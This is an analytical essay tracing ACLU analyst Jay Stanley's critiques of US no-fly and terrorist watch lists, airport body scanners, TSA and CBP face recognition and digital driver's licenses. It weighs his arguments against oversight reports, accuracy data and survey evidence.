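US agencies send most names to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a database on international terrorism. The FBI-run screening center draws on that database for the master watch list, which includes the no-fly and selectee lists. The counterterrorism center's database has grown at least sixfold since Stanley wrote, according to the latest figure in the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* gives the newest count of the master list, which comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency.

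| List | Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterterrorism center's database | 2006 | 350,000 to 400,000 names | Stanley |
| | 2016 | About 1.5 million people | Kahan |
| | 2020 | About 2.5 million identities | Congressional Research Service |
| Master watch list | 2013 | 680,000 people | Common Dreams |
| | 2017 | About 1.2 million people | Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez |
| | January 2025 report | More than one million people, about 6,000 of them American | Just Security |
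| No-fly and selectee lists together | 2006 | 119,000 names | Stanley |
| No-fly list alone | 2013 | More than 47,000 people | Common Dreams |
| | Early 2017 | About 81,000 names | Kahan |
| | 2019 | More than 1.5 million entries | Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez |

The 2019 figure comes from a copy that a hacker group obtained. Each alias and alternative spelling can be a separate entry, so the copy probably covers far fewer than 1.5 million people. The leak also let outsiders look for bias, and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, concluded that nearly all the names on the leaked no-fly and selectee lists were Muslim. In 2006, Stanley had complained that travelers could not find out whether officials had singled them out for their religion.

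The master list requires "reasonable suspicion", a much weaker standard than the proof needed for a criminal conviction. Officials can list someone whom a jury has acquitted of terrorism, and the screening center accepts almost every nomination. The no-fly list requires more, generally a threat to aviation or the ability to carry out an attack. The Ninth Circuit held that the no-fly criteria were not unconstitutionally vague, but criteria can pass that test without being as tight as Stanley wanted.

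The meaning of "terrorist" has also widened. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* that border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, and attributes the rise to the government's designation of drug cartels as terrorist groups. Border encounters don't show how many names the no-fly list has gained. But Stanley had worried that careless merging would put drug suspects on a terrorism list, and the designations now give officials a formal reason to put some of them there.

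GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in March 2025 on preventing and correcting watch list errors. The oversight board had made its own recommendations in January 2025, but by April 2026 it had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

### A list for unruly passengers

In February 2022, Delta's chief executive, Edward Bastian, asked the US attorney general to support a national no-fly list of people convicted of disrupting a flight. Airlines had reported 5,981 unruly passengers to the Federal Aviation Administration the year before, and 4,290 of those reports involved masks. Delta had already banned 1,900 people for refusing to wear one, according to Connecticut Public's *Experts say Delta's call for an unruly passenger no-fly list* (2022). A banned passenger could still fly with a competitor,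 which the airlines wanted to prevent.

In *Airlines Want the Government to Create a New Passenger No-Fly List*, Stanley (2022) raised many of the same questions he had raised in 2006. He asked who would decide, which offenses would count, how the government would correct errors and how people would get off the list. He also worried that airline staff might treat a passenger badly and then report the passenger for getting upset.

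Limiting the list to people with convictions, as Bastian proposed, would meet much of the 2006 test, since a defendant gets a hearing before a judge and sees the evidence. Stanley acknowledged that this would resolve some of his concerns but still opposed the list. He argued that assault on an aircraft was already a crime and that an automatic ban would take away the judge's power to fit the punishment to the person. A ban might matter little to someone who flies once a year, but someone who flies to work every week could lose a livelihood. It could also be hard on residents of Hawaii or Guam, who have no regular boat service to the mainland.

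He therefore went further than he had on terrorism in 2006, when he accepted a list in principle and demanded fair procedures. Here he thought that even someone fairly convicted should not normally lose the right to fly. The difference makes sense if the terrorist list exists to prevent attacks and the airline list to punish bad behavior. Supporters of the airline list could answer that a passenger who has assaulted a flight attendant may do it again, so a ban also protects people. Stanley's post does not really address that, though his objection to automatic bans would not rule out a judge imposing one on a repeat offender.

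He also told NPR that the system for punishing passengers would "long outlast the current circumstances" if incidents fell after the pandemic. A group of senators also opposed the plan, though Senator Cynthia Lummis mainly objected that it would equate people frustrated by mask rules with violent extremists (Office of Senator Lummis, *Lummis, Colleagues to DOJ*). Papers, Please! reported in *Airlines want even more people put on the no-fly list* that some airlines and their allies resumed the campaign the next year.

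## How has he judged body scanners and face recognition at checkpoints?

Stanley became less critical of body scanners once the TSA stopped showing its officers images of naked passengers. He has been more critical of face recognition, mainly because of what he thinks it will lead to.

### From naked images to outlines

The TSA bought two kinds of scanner. Backscatter machines aimed weak X-rays at a passenger standing against a wall-like panel and recorded the rays that scattered back. Millimeter wave machines, which are glass booths, use radio waves that pass through clothing and reflect off the skin. Both produced a detailed picture of the naked body, which an officer in a separate room checked for hidden objects. The TSA blurred the faces and promised not to keep the images.

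In an unsigned backgrounder issued two weeks after the failed Christmas Day bombing of 2009, the ACLU (2010) called body scanning a "virtual strip search" and pointed out that the images showed colostomy bags as well as private parts. It would accept a scan in place of a strip search when officers had reasonable suspicion, but not as a routine check.

The ACLU also doubted that scanners would work. The Christmas Day attacker had molded his explosives to his body, and a scanner might have missed them. Heathrow airport had given up its scanners after a four-year test. An attacker could also put explosives in a carry-on bag, choose a checkpoint without a scanner or hide the bomb inside his body, as a man trying to kill a Saudi prince had done the previous September. At $200,000 each, machines for every checkpoint at more than 450 airports would cost a great deal. The ACLU gave good reasons to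 think that a determined attacker could evade the scanners, but it did not consider that evading them may force him to use a bomb that is harder to build and set off.

In July 2011, the TSA announced software that shows officers the same generic outline for every passenger and highlights any spot where the computer detects something unusual. In *TSA Scanners Start Moving From Naked Bodies to Stick-Figure Outlines*, Stanley (2011) called this "a significant improvement for privacy". He credited public pressure for the change and thought the TSA should have used such software from the start.

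He did not accept the TSA's claim that it had eliminated the privacy concerns. The machines were still searching under people's clothes, and a prosthetic breast or a catheter could still set off an alarm. If the new software raised more false alarms than human viewers had, officers would do more pat-downs. The machines could also still store the raw images, even if nobody at the checkpoint saw them. The software ran only on the millimeter wave machines, about half of those in use.

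In 2010, the ACLU predicted that the government would strip away safeguards once the public accepted the scanners, and it named automated image analysis as especially vulnerable. Congress instead made that safeguard compulsory, requiring outline software on every scanner by a final deadline of June 2013. Rapiscan, which made the backscatter machines, could not supply the software, so the TSA ended the contract and the company had to remove its machines at its own expense, according to the TSA's *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated* (2013).

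The TSA said in 2013 that body scans were optional, but in December 2015 it gave itself the power to require them of some passengers. Stanley has cited this as a reason to doubt that face recognition will stay optional. In 2020 he wrote that the TSA had made the scans mandatory, which overstated the change, since most passengers can still ask for a pat-down.

By 2018 he was urging the TSA to invest in physical security, including machines that scan passengers as they walk down a hallway (Stanley, 2018, *How the TSA's Facial Recognition Plan Will Go Far Beyond the Airport*). Such machines would suit his preference for looking for weapons over judging people, but they would also be easy to install elsewhere. He has also warned about security measures spreading beyond airports. Bag searches came to airports after the hijackings of the 1960s and 1970s, and have since reached offices, schools,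 museums and stadiums.

In December 2023, he wrote in an ACLU post that "point-and-shoot" chemical detectors raised privacy and constitutional issues. The ACLU's 2010 backgrounder had recommended walk-through explosives detectors as a less intrusive alternative to body scanners. Passengers know when they are walking through a portal, but an officer can point a handheld device at someone without their knowledge.

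### How the cameras match faces

The TSA uses one-to-one matching at the ordinary identity check. If the software finds no match, an officer compares the traveler with the document by eye, according to *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

In one-to-many matching, the traveler shows no document. The camera sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which searches for the same face in a gallery of people due to travel that day. The TSA uses this method for PreCheck Touchless ID, an opt-in service for members of trusted traveler programs. CBP also uses it at boarding gates for international flights, where the gallery holds passport and visa photos of everyone booked on the flight.

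The TSA airport counts below are from van der Velde's *TSA's face scan is two programs* (2026), and the CBP count is from Biometric Update's *TSA targets 400 US airports for biometrics rollout*.

| Program | Compares the face with | Who takes part | Airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA identity check | The photo on the traveler's document | Anyone who does not decline | About 350 |
| TSA PreCheck Touchless ID | A gallery of participants expected at that airport that day | Trusted travelers who opt in | 65 |
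| CBP border checks | Passport, visa and other government photos | International travelers, with no right to decline for non-citizens | 238 in December 2024, 14 of them abroad |

The figure of 350 comes from an undated TSA fact sheet and may include machines that do not yet match faces. In May 2023, the TSA was testing face matching at only 16 airports, as Fortune (2023) reported.

### Where Stanley thinks this leads

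In 2018 the TSA published a plan to extend biometrics from international travelers to PreCheck members and then to everyone else. Stanley wrote that it read "like a parody of warnings against 'slippery slopes'". Homeland Security officials had told him and others about airports where travelers would use their faces as passports and even to pay for duty-free goods. He argued that once the government had built the cameras and databases, police, other agencies and retailers would want to use them too.

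*U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Airport Face Recognition Program* (Stanley, 2020) lays out a seven-step path for the expansion of face recognition. The system becomes established at boarding gates, spreads to TSA checkpoints and takes in more and more travelers. The government then makes it compulsory and adds checks against watch lists, criminal records and immigration files. Airlines add their own uses, and finally face recognition is used outside the airport.

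He objected to CBP's existing program because it collected photos of the public on a mass scale and was compulsory for non-citizens. CBP deletes citizens' photos within 12 hours but keeps non-citizens' photos longer, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases 'comprehensive' report on use of face biometric systems*. A rule in force since December 2025 lets DHS require non-citizens to be photographed when they enter and leave the country.

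Stanley also criticized the airlines' role in face recognition. CBP wanted exit checks at the border but did not want to pay for them, so it pressed airlines to supply the cameras and staff. The airlines had their own reasons to agree, such as faster check-in and bag drop. CBP said airlines could not keep the photos, but Stanley pointed out that no law or regulation forbade it. He added that Secure Flight had already made passengers give airlines their birth dates and left the airlines free to use them as they liked.

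But he was less concerned about one-to-one face matching, which he wrote "could easily be a self-contained" system that stores no data and raises few privacy issues. PCLOB's staff reached a similar view five years later. They saw a limited risk of expansion or misuse in one-to-one matching and a greater risk in one-to-many matching, because the government could more easily adapt it to look for people of interest.

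PCLOB's staff and Stanley disagree mostly about whether rules can keep the use of face recognition from expanding. The staff recommended clear limits, logs, audits and a public debate before any expansion. Stanley expected officials to loosen such limits step by step, each time citing a serious problem that the system could help solve. The department's handling of its own face recognition directive suggests that the safeguards the staff recommended might not last. The department took the directive off its website in February 2025 and did not clarify whether it still applied, as the Algorithmic Justice League noted. According to EPIC, the department's chief privacy officer had never carried out the compliance review that the directive required.

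One-to-many matching has since spread from 10 airports in the spring of 2025 to 65, though it remains limited to trusted travelers who choose it. A TSA spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that passengers "absolutely appreciate" the speed.

### Declining the photo

The TSA's main reply to critics of face recognition is that it is voluntary. The agency promises in a fact sheet that travelers who decline the photo will not wait longer or lose their place in line. Stanley accepted in 2018 that a voluntary system was better than a mandatory one, but thought the agency might make declining so inconvenient that only "the stubborn" would bother.

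The Algorithmic Justice League surveyed travelers about their experiences through its website, social media and newsletters. It analyzed 420 responses about flights between March 2024 and June 2025.

- 55.5% had not seen a sign about the right to decline, and 74% said they had received no clear information.
- 237 asked to opt out. Of these, 195 succeeded, 29 did not, and the rest were mostly unsure.
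- 174 did not ask, and 83 of them had not known that they could.
- 82 said the camera scanned them before they had a chance to decline, and 29 said an officer told them it was "too late".

People chose whether to answer, so these percentages do not apply to travelers in general. The survey probably attracted people with a complaint, but the same campaign told people about their right to opt out, so respondents may have known more about it than most passengers do. The League's best-known figure, that officers did not tell 99% of respondents about the option, is weaker than it looks. Only four people said an officer had asked for their consent, but officers could have mentioned the option to others without asking for consent.

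Even so, the survey records dozens of cases in which officers did not follow TSA policy. PCLOB's staff, working from government records, also found evidence of inconsistent practice. The TSA logged only 97 complaints about face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, when it was receiving about 2,000 reports of all kinds a day. But its complaint system had no category for face recognition, so the low number is not very reassuring.

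### Deleting the data

The TSA also says it deletes the photos. In one-to-one matching, the machine keeps the live photo and document data for a few seconds. In one-to-many matching, the TSA and CBP delete the live photo within 24 hours. The TSA keeps some data longer to test accuracy and says it notifies the passengers affected, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Rolls Out Facial Recognition at 84 Airports, Raising Privacy Concerns*.

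The department's inspector general examined these promises and published a summary in September 2026. Van der Velde reports that the machines deleted images on time in routine operation. But while troubleshooting, the company that supplies them had been able to extract passenger information, including images of licenses and passports, "without TSA's knowledge". The TSA did not track what the company took, could not verify that it had deleted the data, and did not tell the passengers.

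*DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*, a post by Cope and Ladun (2026) for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, highlights the inspector general's phrase "significant weakness". The public summary does not show that anyone misused the images. The TSA agreed to all three recommendations on privacy, though one was still unresolved later that month.

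Declining the photo would not have helped, because a traveler who declines still has to put a license or passport in the machine. Another safeguard the TSA advertises, turning photos into mathematical templates that nobody can convert back into a picture, would not have helped either, because the company had access to the document images themselves. Stanley raised a similar problem in 2011, when he warned that body scanners could store naked images whether or not officers looked at them.

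Wilkinson (2026) reports in *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* that the inspector general also found weak controls on who could get into the TSA's computer systems. An attacker could exploit these weaknesses to reach sensitive information.

### Errors and impostors

In his 2020 paper, Stanley pointed to growing evidence that face recognition was biased or inaccurate. A federal study had found the year before that some algorithms produced up to 100 times more false matches for people from some countries than for people from others. The TSA says its algorithms are much better, and the evidence on this point has become more favorable to the agency.

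PCLOB cites tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. The TSA's one-to-one algorithm mistook two different people for the same person in at most 0.001% of comparisons, or one in 100,000. It failed to recognize the right person 0.19% of the time on average and 0.21% of the time for West Africans, the group with the highest rate, a difference of two failures per 10,000 travelers. In the department's own tests, accuracy was above 99% and did not differ by age, gender, race or skin tone.

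About 2.5 million people pass through TSA checkpoints each day. If all of them had their faces matched, an error rate of 0.19% would mean roughly 4,700 failed matches a day. Most of those travelers would only have to wait while an officer looked at their document.

A mistake would matter much more if the government took Stanley's fifth step and compared faces with a gallery of suspects. The laboratory measured a false positive rate of 0.3% for the TSA's one-to-many algorithm. At that rate, checking every passenger would wrongly flag about 7,400 people a day as suspects. The true number would depend on the size of the gallery, since a larger one offers more chances of a wrong match.

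Laboratory accuracy also doesn't show how much the cameras improve safety. PCLOB's staff accepted that good software is better than trained people at comparing faces in good light, and thought it very likely that the cameras improved identity checks. But the TSA had no figures on how many impostors it caught or missed, so the staff could not say how much the system added to security. Face matching also wouldn't catch the attacker the ACLU imagined in 2003, who carries a license with a stolen identity and his own photo.

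Stanley argued in 2018 that identity-based security "is never subject to feedback or testing", because attacks on aircraft are too rare to learn from. This is a strong argument about whether knowing who people are prevents attacks, but it is less convincing about impostors, because the government can send testers with false documents to a checkpoint and count how many get through. Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026) reports that the inspector general ran covert tests, which led to six recommendations, and that the TSA rejected one of them. The details are classified, so the public still can't see how well the cameras perform.

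### Licenses on a phone

Stanley's more recent work deals with digital driver's licenses, which the TSA accepts at some checkpoints. The traveler taps a phone on a reader or shows it a code, agrees to share the information, and looks into the camera, according to the TSA's *Digital Identity and Facial Recognition Technology*. Anyone who doesn't want to be photographed has to say so before presenting the license.

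In an October 2023 post, he argued that the TSA should not force "a bad digital ID system" on the country. Testifying to a House committee that December, Stanley (2023) doubted that the agency had the authority to grant the temporary waivers it had proposed for digital licenses. He was also concerned about how closely the TSA was working with Apple, to which it had signed over patents on its checkpoint system for these licenses.

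His main privacy objection is to digital licenses that contact the government whenever someone uses them. A state never finds out when someone shows a plastic license in a shop, but a digital license can report each use. That would give the government a record of where people go, and of what they do online as more websites ask for identification. He called this "an Orwellian nightmare" in the ACLU's *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm*.

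By November 2025, when he warned of a "Great Internet Lockdown" in an ACLU post, he was mostly concerned with issues outside the airport. Stanley (2026) told another House committee in July that digital licenses would lead to an explosion in demands for identification. Proving your identity online is a nuisance today, which discourages companies from asking for it. If it took one tap, many more would ask, including some with no real need to know.

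Supporters of digital licenses can answer that a well-designed one reveals less than a plastic card, for example by confirming that someone is over 21 without giving a name or address. But this would not reduce the number of requests for identification, which is what worries Stanley.

### The Traveler Privacy Protection Act

Senator Jeff Merkley introduced a bill in 2023 to ban the TSA's use of face recognition, and it died without a vote. The milder Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025 would require the TSA to get travelers' clear consent before collecting biometric data, bar passive surveillance and set deadlines for deleting images, according to Dallas Weekly. Every checkpoint would also have to offer another way to prove identity.

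The most practical objection to asking for consent is the time it would take. If it added two seconds per passenger, officers would spend nearly 1,400 more hours a day on identity checks nationwide. The TSA could avoid much of that by asking at check-in, as it already does for Touchless ID. The TSA would also have to get consent before the camera turns on, which would address the complaint of the 82 survey respondents who had no chance to decline.

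The bill has sponsors in both parties but was still in committee in late September 2026. That month, lawmakers revived a broader proposal to halt federal biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorized it (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).
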